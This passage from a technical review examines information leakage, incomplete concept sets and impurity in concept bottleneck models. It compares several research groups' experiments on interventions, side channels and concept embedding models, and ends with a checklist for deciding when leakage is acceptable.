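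The other two designs need a different explanation, because corrections don't erase the side channel or the image-specific information in the vectors. Their label predictors probably learned to rely on this information and make little use of the concepts. An incomplete concept set strengthens that tendency because it makes the named concepts less useful. A correction can therefore fail because it removes information the label predictor relies on, or because it changes concepts the predictor hardly uses.

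A side channel need not have this effect. Havasi and colleagues trained side-channel models on incomplete concept sets and then corrected the concepts. On the hospital records, the corrections worked as well as in a model trained on every concept. On CUB, they worked less well for the first one or two groups of concepts and then caught up. These label predictors had learned from true concept labels alongside the side channel, so training favored using both.

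The two groups disagree about complete concept sets. Havasi and colleagues found that soft models trained sequentially or jointly responded badly to interventions on both CUB and the hospital records. The jointly trained models deteriorated quickly and still got labels wrong even with every concept supplied. Espinosa Zarlenga found that every leaky design improved with interventions on complete CUB.

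Model selection may explain part of the difference. Espinosa Zarlenga reused settings that researchers had chosen for the 2025 study by accuracy under intervention on validation data. Havasi and colleagues tested a fixed range of λ from 1 to 0.001, so some of their models had very weak concept supervision. The two studies also used different image networks. Together, they suggest that leakage on a complete concept set can put interventions at risk, and that careful model selection can reduce this risk.

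Leakage can cause a model to improve under correction. A concept embedding model computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent. A correction selects the vector that matches the true value. Parisini and colleagues found that, in some models that received corrections during training, the matching vector carried more label information than the other, which they call "alignment leakage". It appeared on CUB and the three-number data but not on their other three datasets.

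Suppose the vector for the true value of *a* also encodes *d*, while the vector for the false value doesn't. Correcting a mistake about *a* then also supplies *d*, and accuracy improves by more than *a* alone could explain. For such models, improved accuracy after corrections is weak evidence that the label predictor uses the concept as a person would.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Leaked information that survives a correction helps on photographs like those in training, because the label predictor can still use it to make up for missing concepts. On photographs unlike those in training, it can become the main problem, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) call leakage poisoning.

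In one experiment, researchers added "salt and pepper" noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and then supplied the correct concepts. This imitates a case where an x-ray is too grainy for the model to process well but a doctor can still interpret it. Once every concept was correct, a standard model was equally accurate on clean and noisy pictures. Each correction had replaced a concept output with a constant, so nothing from the noisy picture reached the label predictor.

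A concept embedding model remained much less accurate on the noisy pictures even after every concept was corrected, because the vectors that the corrections selected still came from the noisy pictures. In a two-dimensional plot of all the vectors, those from clean and noisy pictures formed separate groups both before and after the corrections.

They propose a minimum standard for such cases. After a correction, a model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that uses only the corrected concepts. In the majority example with a and b corrected, the minimum is 75%. If noise only made the model's prediction of d random, accuracy would fall to 75% and the model would still meet the standard. A model can do worse only if the noise also spoils predictions that a and b alone would determine, for instance because it produces vectors unlike any in the label predictor's training data.

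Concept embedding models often fell below this standard. The researchers' design, which reduces the image-specific part of a vector when the model's concept prediction is uncertain, mostly met it. On noisy animal photographs with 9 concepts, this design improved on the ordinary embedding model by up to about 48%. It did not always regain the accuracy it had on clean pictures, and it fell short of the standard on one dataset whose concept labels came from CLIP.

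Corrections don't prevent all of the damage from noise, since people may run a model on noisy pictures without correcting it. On CUB with 22 concepts, the embedding model's accuracy without corrections was 74.4% on clean pictures and 24.1% when noise affected 5% of the pixels. Noise also harms ordinary networks, so leakage doesn't explain the whole drop.

A misleading cue can cause the same trouble without any noise. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2023) gave each class of drawn shapes its own background colour in 75% of the training pictures. The concepts alone determined the label, so the model didn't need the colour. On test pictures without the colours, it predicted the concepts about as well as a model trained without the colours, but it had trouble predicting the labels. Its impurity scores were also higher.

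The researchers suspect that the concept outputs encoded the background colour. By the definitions used here, this is leakage with a complete concept set. The leakage raised accuracy while the colours matched the classes and lowered it when they didn't, and it couldn't be detected from the model's concept accuracy.

### Three conclusions a reader may draw from a concept score

Mahinpei and colleagues use the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from movement data, with "increased tremors" as one of its concepts. If that concept's score is high and the model predicts the disease, a reader may conclude that the patient has increased tremors, that the tremors led to the prediction, and that tremors are associated with the disease. Any one of these conclusions can be wrong on its own.

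Incompleteness does not affect whether the model correctly reports that a patient has tremors. Leakage and impurity need not affect this either, since an output can carry extra information and still round to the right value, but they do make the unrounded number misleading. In the four-valued output from the majority example, 0.7 means that d is 0, though it looks like a less confident version of 0.9. Havasi and colleagues point out that a person can't tell whether a score reflects the concept or encodes something else.

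Heavy leakage can also make the rounded values wrong. For example, Havasi and colleagues' joint model with λ = 0.01 got the full concept list right for only 0.1% of photographs. This may not be obvious from average concept accuracy. If mistakes were independent, a model that got 94% of individual concepts right would get all 112 right about 0.1% of the time.

Leakage most damages the second conclusion, that the tremors led to the prediction. One way to measure a concept's importance is to reverse its value and count how often the prediction changes. In the majority task, reversing any one of the three true bits changes the label half the time, so all three are equally important.

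Suppose instead that only a and b have outputs, and the output for a also encodes d. When a is reversed by overwriting its output with 0 or 1, the label predictor computes its prediction as if d had the same value. If a was 1, the new prediction is always 0, while the old one was 1 in three cases out of four. The same holds with 0 and 1 swapped if a was 0, so reversing a changes the prediction 75% of the time. Reversing b changes it 50% of the time, so a appears 1.5 times as important as b because d's effect is attributed to a.

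Mahinpei and colleagues saw such a distortion in their three-number models, where the first concept appeared more important than it was. The distortion was larger in their concept-whitening experiment. There, "is a 1" and "is a 2" were equally important for telling whether a digit was below 4, but the model's final layer gave them weights of 0.874 and 0.056.

The exact ratio means little, because the weights come from one training run and a weight's size also depends on how much its input varies. Still, someone who read these weights as an explanation would have concluded that the second concept hardly mattered. Each of the model's dimensions contained information about all three digits, so impurity alone could have produced this result, because the model could have taken the second concept's information from another dimension.

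The third conclusion is about the world rather than the model. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a predicted tremor score can be a strong sign of Parkinson's even if tremors and the disease are not strongly correlated in the data. In their digit experiment, an extreme case, the output for "is a four" helped predict whether digits were odd or even, although the data contained no fours. Impurity can also give the false impression that tremors and the disease are strongly correlated if the tremor output encodes another symptom.

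Incompleteness can make real correlations easy to misread. Suppose a bird's species depends only on its tail colour, the wings match the tail on 90% of birds, and annotators recorded only the wings. A wing output that encodes nothing but wing colour still predicts the species with 90% accuracy. The correlation is real, but it would be wrong to infer that wing colour itself determines the species.

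Parisini and colleagues describe a medical case in which several of these problems occur together. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, a measure of how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade.

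A clinician could then see the right grade and a sensible recommendation but draw the wrong connection between them. If she corrected the grade, she might also erase the signs of spread, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to the grade. This hypothetical case requires the biopsy image to contain some sign of spread. If it contains none, no information about spread can leak, and the model's recommendations will be worse.

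### Are incomplete explanations a problem without leakage?

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that critics blame leakage for a limit that incompleteness imposes anyway. If the concept set lacks something the label depends on, the concepts cannot fully explain any model's predictions, whether or not the model leaks.

This is true of explaining the label but not of explaining the model. Suppose a model has clean outputs for a and b only. Its prediction depends only on these, so a table with four rows, one for each combination of a and b, reproduces all its predictions. The model is wrong on a quarter of photographs, and its concepts can't explain why the true label differs from the prediction, but a reader can always tell how the model reached its answer.

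If the output for a also encodes d, the reader sees the same rounded concepts but can no longer reproduce the predictions from them. When a is 1 and b is 0, the model predicts 1 for some photographs and 0 for others, depending on d. The rounded concepts leave 0.5 bit of uncertainty about the model's prediction, compared with zero for the clean model. Because of leakage, the explanation is missing this half bit, which is also the information that makes the leaky model more accurate.

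Impurity alone does no such harm as long as every output rounds to the correct value. If the output for a also encodes b, the prediction still depends only on a and b, so the four-row table still works. The explanation fails only if it has to show which output the label predictor used, or if the two outputs that encode b disagree about its value.

The reply is therefore right that removing leakage would not make an incomplete concept set explain the label, but leakage still harms the explanation. Even if a leaky model's partial explanations are useful, they help a reader check the model's reasoning less than those of a model without leakage would.

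The table compares the three failures on each promise.

| | Accuracy | Interventions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incompleteness** | Limits any model that doesn't leak, and can make concept mistakes more costly | Corrections help only up to the ceiling; some leaky models stop improving altogether | The concepts can fully explain a clean model, but not the label |
| **Leakage** | Usually raises accuracy on familiar inputs; can lower it when the leaked cue changes | A correction can erase needed information, or have little effect because the label predictor relies on something else; leaks that survive can mislead on unfamiliar inputs | Hides part of the reason for a prediction, distorts the importance of concepts and can suggest false associations |
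| **Impurity** | Cannot raise the ceiling; may help to recover badly predicted concepts | Correcting one output can leave a wrong copy elsewhere, or erase another concept | Gives one concept credit for another |

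## When leakage is harmless

Leakage can make corrections fail, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that it doesn't have to, and that accurate models often need to leak.

### Why a model might need to leak

Complete concept sets are hard to obtain. Annotating every training example is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every property that a future label will depend on. Language models can list concepts more cheaply, but only concepts that people can put into words and that another model can recognise in the input, which rules out many specialised tasks. If the set is incomplete and the concept outputs carry no other information, the model can't be more accurate than the best predictor that uses those concepts alone. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that developers must either make use of leakage or accept that concept bottleneck models are unsuitable for most real tasks.

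Parisini and colleagues start from the same premise and lean towards the second option. They write that if more annotations aren't available, the task is "not amenable to a concept-based approach" with that dataset. The choice depends partly on how serious a mistake would be and partly on whether annotation is really impossible. The argument for leakage is strongest when the missing property is hard to name or too expensive to annotate. It doesn't apply to complete concept sets, because they have no missing information for leakage to supply.

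*Position: In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* is listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning. It is a position paper, written to argue for a view, and Espinosa Zarlenga describes its experiments as simple illustrations.

### Two conditions and a loss

Espinosa Zarlenga calls harmless leakage "benign" and defines it by splitting each concept's representation into two parts. Vᵢ is the part that an intervention on concept i changes, and Rᵢ is the part that it leaves alone. R stands for all the untouched parts together, including any side channel. There are two conditions:

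sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localization: I(Y; Vᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means "all concepts except i". Sufficiency requires the untouched parts to contain all the label information that the concepts lack. Localization requires the changeable part of a concept's representation to give the label predictor as much information about the label as the true concept would.

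In the majority example with a and b annotated, where the model encodes d matters for sufficiency. If the output for a is a single number that encodes both a and d, a correction overwrites the whole number. R then holds zero bits, while the concept set lacks 0.5 bit. If d travels in a side channel, R holds the full 0.5 bit, and no correction can erase it.

To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

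L_int = average label loss when every concept is set to its true value.

A theorem connects this loss to the first condition. Once every concept is corrected, the label predictor receives C and R. The lowest average cross-entropy it can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so minimising the loss is the same as maximising I(Y; R | C), which can't exceed I(Y; X | C). In the majority example, the loss falls from 0.5 bit to zero as the side channel learns d.

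The theorem assumes that a correction sets the concept to its true value and leaves R unchanged. It also assumes that the label predictor can represent the true label probabilities, which is doubtful for the linear predictors in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments because they can't use every combination of concepts. Finally, the theorem describes the minimum over the whole data distribution, which training on a finite sample may not find.

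The theorem also doesn't cover localization. If the side channel carries the label itself instead of d, L_int is again zero, but the label predictor can ignore a and b, and correcting them would then not change its prediction.

Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions before complicated ones, discourages the side channel from encoding the concepts again. When L_int supplies the true concepts, the network only has to learn what they lack. Learning the concepts a second time would make the solution more complicated, so training should favour using the supplied values. This is plausible but unproven. The ordinary label loss encourages the side channel to encode the concepts again, because a second prediction of them makes the label prediction more accurate when the model's first concept predictions contain mistakes.

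### A leaky model that accepts corrections

The main experiment used CUB with 22 of its 112 concepts. The leaky model had 500 unnamed outputs in addition to the 22 named ones and was trained with L_int. The baseline was an independently trained model, which has little opportunity to use leaked information.

| | Leaky model with L_int | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
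| Average concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The leaky model also improved more when simulated users corrected its concepts. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model with every concept corrected. This is good evidence that the side channel supplied information that the 22 concepts lack. The 26-point difference before any correction is harder to interpret, because mistakes in predicting the 22 concepts made the independent model much less accurate, and the side channel could have made up for some of them by carrying a second estimate of the same concepts.

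Because both label predictors are linear, Espinosa Zarlenga could also compare which outputs they relied on. For each species, he took the five outputs with the largest weights in each model and counted how many the two lists shared:

- The leaky model and the independent model shared 4.31 on average.
- Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45.
- A leaky model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent model.

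Two random lists of five from 522 outputs would share about 0.05 entries on average, so the overlap of 4.31 is not a coincidence. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone should call the independent model interpretable but not the leaky one, when both give most weight to nearly the same concepts.

The overlap in the five largest weights shows that the leaky model ranks the named concepts much as a clean model does, but not that those concepts account for most of its predictions. The five largest weights may be a small part of the total. If five named outputs have weights of 1 and 500 unnamed outputs have weights of 0.1, the top five are all named, but the unnamed outputs have ten times as much weight in total. A weight's effect also depends on how much its input varies.

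Another experiment used an ordinary opaque network with no concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 neurons in its second-to-last layer, assigned each to a concept, and replaced their values with the true concept labels when computing L_int. The trained network became more accurate as simulated users corrected these neurons. Each neuron also came to track its assigned concept, with an average AUC of 80.8%.

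This supports the hypothesis that L_int encourages localization, although the network did receive concept labels through L_int. It also shows that a model can use corrections without being easy to interpret. The label predictor had learned to use a true value at a given neuron, whether or not the network's own value there was accurate. Those neurons had an AUC of 80.8%, so a person reading them would see many more mistakes than in the leaky model with a concept loss.

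L_int also made other designs respond to corrections, including concept embedding models trained without practice corrections, and it increased the training time of one such model by only about 10%. The pattern held on four further tasks, including one with 717 types of scene and about 20 photographs of each. The one exception, which fits the theory, was a task on animal photographs with 9 of 85 concepts. Joint models that passed on one probability per concept started out more accurate than independent models, but their accuracy fell when corrections began, because each correction overwrote the information leaked through that concept's probability.

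### A clean model that fails the definition

The majority example with d in a separate channel looks like an ideal case of benign leakage. The outputs for a and b are exact, the channel carries only d, and the label predictor takes a majority vote of the three. Accuracy is 100%, and if the model predicted a incorrectly, correcting it could only help.

Sufficiency holds, with 0.5 bit on each side. For localization, the left side is what the output for a adds for someone who already knows b and d. It settles the label when b and d disagree, which is half the time, so it is worth 0.5 bit. The right side is what the true value of a adds for someone who knows only b:

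I(Y; a | b) = H(Y | b) − H(Y | a, b) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bit.

The two sides differ by 0.189 bit, so the model fails a condition that it should pass. They differ because only the left side conditions on d, and a is more informative when d is known.

The mismatch can also go the other way. In the earlier example, tail colour alone determines a bird's species, but annotators recorded only the wings, which match the tail on 90% of birds. If the wing output is exact and a side channel carries the tail colour, the wing output adds no information on the left, while the true wing label provides 0.531 bit on the right.

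A model can meet both conditions even if its channel duplicates concepts that people may want to correct. Suppose the channel carries d on every photograph, a copy of a on 38% of photographs, and a copy of b on another random 38%. The output for a then adds 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.31 bit, because it adds nothing when the channel already has a copy. The same holds for b, so the model meets both conditions.

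Espinosa Zarlenga describes benign leakage as necessary for a model to be both accurate and correctable. The clean model is a counterexample to the condition as written, but not to the idea behind it. Adding the missing information U to the right side, giving I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ, U), makes the condition work in all three cases. The clean majority model then has 0.5 bit on both sides, the wing model has zero on both, and the copying model fails with 0.31 against 0.5. But U is known only in artificial data, so a more practical check on real data is whether the side channel predicts the named concepts better than the information it is supposed to carry would.

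### Corrections made one at a time

The two conditions don't guarantee that corrections help, either. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that the effect of a correction also depends on the label predictor. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that correcting a concept can raise the squared error by an arbitrarily large amount, even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency is as close to exact as one likes.

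For example, suppose the label is d, and the only annotated concept, a, is unrelated to it. The side channel carries d and a copy of the model's prediction for a. Both conditions hold exactly. The label predictor outputs d when the value it receives for a matches the copy, and the opposite of d when it doesn't. Without corrections the two always match, so accuracy is 100%. If the model is wrong about a on 10% of photographs, correcting those mistakes creates mismatches that never occurred in training, and accuracy drops to 90%.

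This predictor is contrived, and training with L_int would eliminate it, because L_int includes the true value of a alongside the channel. But L_int covers only the case where every concept is correct. If a person corrects three of 50 concepts, the predictor receives a mixture of true and predicted values that L_int never includes.

Verghese and colleagues tested partial corrections on CUB, using models with a side channel and 80 sets of 50 concepts. For each model, they corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and recorded the average label loss after every step. Without L_int, correcting all the concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 on average. With L_int, it lowered the loss by 0.0019 on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss was still higher at some step than before any correction.

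They then added a second training penalty, which applies when correcting one more concept, after a random set of others has been corrected, increases the label loss. The share of correction orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the largest increase in loss along the way fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004 on average. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

The percentages overstate the problem, because an entire order counts as harmful if there is even a tiny increase at any of its 50 steps, and an increase of 0.0004 would rarely matter. But each increase is an average over many photographs, so it could hide a larger harm to a few of them. The losses also made the explanations slightly worse. The average squared error of the concept predictions was 0.141 without either addition, 0.156 with L_int and 0.146 with both.

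Leakage did more harm when the concept set was less complete, both here and in artificial data. It is therefore least reliable when concepts are corrected in a very incomplete set, which is where Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage most necessary.

### The case for removing everything else

Almudévar and colleagues enforce their stricter standard, that each representation should contain only its own concept, with a design called the minimal concept bottleneck model. For a yes-or-no concept, its penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) becomes the squared distance between the representation and a target value, which is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. This penalizes any variation that could carry extra information. The model also adds random noise to each representation, which makes small variations harder to read. A correction sets the value to 3 or −3.

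They tested this on five incomplete concept sets. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain pictures of simple objects with known properties, and the label in both is the object's shape. "Leaked" is how much of the uncertainty about the omitted, label-relevant properties the representations remove beyond what the true concepts reveal, as an average percentage.

| Dataset | Leaked, standard model | Leaked, strictest penalty | Label accuracy, standard model | Label accuracy, strictest penalty |
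|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows show how much accuracy a model loses without leakage when the concepts carry little information about the label. On these datasets, two kinds of hard model scored about the same as the strictest penalised model, with perfect concept accuracy, so the concepts probably allow only around 24% and 30%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy is not a failure, because it shows that the predictions no longer depend on hidden information. They are right about the explanation, but few people could use a model with such low accuracy.

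Even a leak that looks small on average can support most of a model's accuracy. On Shapes3D, a weaker penalty cut the leaked percentage to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%. When a stronger penalty removed nearly all of the remaining leakage, accuracy dropped to 32%.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the strictest penalty removed hardly any leaked information but lowered accuracy by three points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leaked information is hard to remove completely on more varied data.

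On CIFAR-10 and CUB, the minimal models responded better to corrections than standard ones, whose errors sometimes increased when many concepts were corrected. The best results came from weak and medium penalties, which left most of the leaked information on these datasets in place. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the fixed targets. Correcting a minimal model inserts a value that the label predictor received constantly during training, whereas correcting a standard model inserts an extreme value from the training data. On AwA2, all the models responded about equally well.

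*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* adds a penalty that limits how much information the concept outputs hold about the input. On CUB, label accuracy in a soft joint model rose from 70.8% to about 72.7%, and on aPY, another dataset of objects with annotated attributes, it rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. On AwA2, accuracy rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. These results don't show that removing label leakage raises accuracy when concepts are missing, because a penalty of this kind can also improve accuracy by reducing overfitting, and the paper measures leakage only with impurity scores.

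Almudévar and colleagues suggest that future work could soften the trade-off by adding an unnamed variable to hold the missing label information while the named representations stay clean. This is close to what Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions are meant to describe. The remaining disagreement is mostly about designs that keep the extra information inside the concept representations.

### Concept embedding models

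Concept embedding models are the most common of these designs. They pass on a mixture of a concept's "present" and "absent" vectors, weighted by the predicted probability. Correcting the concept selects one of the two vectors, so leaked information can survive the correction.

Training usually includes practice corrections, which sometimes replace each predicted concept with its true value (25% of the time in Espinosa Zarlenga's models). He considers this an approximate form of L_int and credits it with making these models correctable.

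Parisini and colleagues are more suspicious of the practice. They found that the label accuracy of these models correlated with the amount of label information in the vectors but not with concept accuracy. Some models with severe leakage lost no label accuracy when every concept was corrected, so a good response to corrections is no evidence that the vectors are free of leakage.

They attribute part of the good response to alignment leakage, the extra label information in the vector that matches the true concept. Their score for it adds two differences:

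- the label information in the "present" vectors when the concept is present, minus the same when it is absent
- the label information in the "absent" vectors when the concept is absent, minus the same when it is present.

On CUB and the three-number data, where alignment leakage appeared, the score was higher in models with stronger concept supervision and more practice corrections. This may not require any elaborate encoding, because a practice correction always selects the matching vector, so training does little to make the other vector informative.

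Alignment leakage was absent on the other three datasets, so it can't explain why interventions worked well there. In those models, both vectors may carry enough leaked information that it makes little difference which one a correction selects.

Both sides test corrections that supply the true value, but these tests can't settle the disagreement. A what-if question would be more informative. If someone asks what the model would predict if a bird's red wing were not red, the model has to use the vector that doesn't match the image. If that vector is uninformative, the answer will be unreliable, even though ordinary corrections work well. Parisini and colleagues conclude that these models may be unsuitable for high-risk uses. The evidence supports this conclusion where people need to ask what-if questions or know the full basis of a prediction, but it is weaker where they only want to correct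 mistakes on familiar data.

### A side channel that can be switched off

As a third option, Havasi and colleagues combine hard concepts with the side channel from their completeness test and let the user decide whether each prediction should use it. Switching the channel off replaces its values with guesses based on the named concepts, and the label predictor averages over those guesses. In the majority example, this makes both values of d equally likely, so accuracy drops from 100% back to the 75% ceiling.

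With the side channel on, these models, trained on incomplete concept sets from CUB and the hospital records, matched the accuracy of a leaky soft model. With it off, they were as accurate as a hard model that never had a side channel. The channel therefore supplied what the soft model had been leaking, and having it available did not make the concepts less useful on their own. As described earlier, corrections also remained effective.

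The main drawback is the extra computation. According to the approximate timings reported, the full model took about five hours to train on CUB, compared with less than one for a soft model. On the hospital records, it took about two and a half hours, compared with eight minutes for the soft model. Much of the extra time comes from predicting the concepts one after another.

A switch doesn't guarantee that the model uses its concepts when the channel is on. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this with a sidechannel independence score. They replace the channel's content with something that doesn't depend on the input and count how often the predicted label stays the same. The clean majority model scores 75%, because its label never changes when a and b agree and changes half the time when they differ.

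Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits themselves, which made the channel unnecessary. This result seems to count against the simplicity-bias hypothesis. The training objective that Debot and Marra write out gives the label predictor the true concepts, much as L_int does, and a predictor that received them would need nothing else for this task. But they present that objective as one of several options, so the evidence is only suggestive.

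Debot and Marra then added a penalty for differences between the predictions with and without the channel. On the digit task, models with a flexible label predictor became accurate without using the channel. Most models with a simple predictor could not be both accurate and independent of the channel, because they used it for combinations of concepts that the predictor couldn't compute. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces whose concepts are incomplete, the accuracy of a linear model that predicted whether a face was young fell only from 84.9% to 84.7%. The model put less total weight on unnamed outputs and more on concepts such as grey hair. The penalty also made models respond better to corrections.

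The score counts only changed answers, so it misses changes in confidence. It also doesn't detect leakage in the concept outputs, so a model with an empty side channel scores 100% even if those outputs leak heavily. Finally, the score needs a larger test set than Debot and Marra suggest. They give a 95% interval of 58% to 62% for a score of 60% on 1,000 examples, but their formula gives about 56% to 64%.

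### A checklist for accepting leakage

None of the three positions justifies leakage that a developer has found but not examined. Four questions help to decide whether to keep it:

1. **Where does the extra information come from?** First check that the concept set is really incomplete. If it is, annotate a few suspected missing properties on a sample and test whether the leaky part of the model predicts them beyond what the true concepts reveal. A property that explains most of the leak, such as scales in a reptile classifier, is a candidate for the concept list. A stamp, a ruler or a particular scanner is a reason to reject the model. For a side channel, also test whether it repeats the named concepts, since those copies will stay wrong when someone corrects the originals.

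2. **Does it survive interventions?** Correct one concept, then a few, then all of them, in many different orders, because good results with everything corrected can hide harm along the way. Test corrections of actual mistakes separately, since those are the ones people will make. With everything corrected, accuracy should be at least as high as the concept-only ceiling. With concept embedding models, also select the vectors that don't match the true concepts, to find out whether what-if questions get sensible answers.

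3. **Does it hold on new data?** Because leaks that survive a correction can mislead the model on unfamiliar inputs, repeat the tests on data from another hospital, camera or season, with and without corrections. If a side channel helps on familiar data and hurts on new data, a model with a switch can fall back on its named concepts. A concept embedding model has no such fallback unless its developer builds one.

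4. **Are partial explanations enough for the use?** Havasi and colleagues would use the side channel when accuracy has priority and a partial explanation will do, and switch it off when a person must know every concept behind a prediction. Someone identifying birds on a walk loses little if the app can explain only part of its answer. A clinician choosing a cancer treatment may need to know that the recommendation depends on something outside the listed concepts. A model with a switch can show both predictions, with the channel on and off. When they differ, the clinician knows that the listed concepts don't explain the recommendation and that she should look for the missing reason before acting on it.
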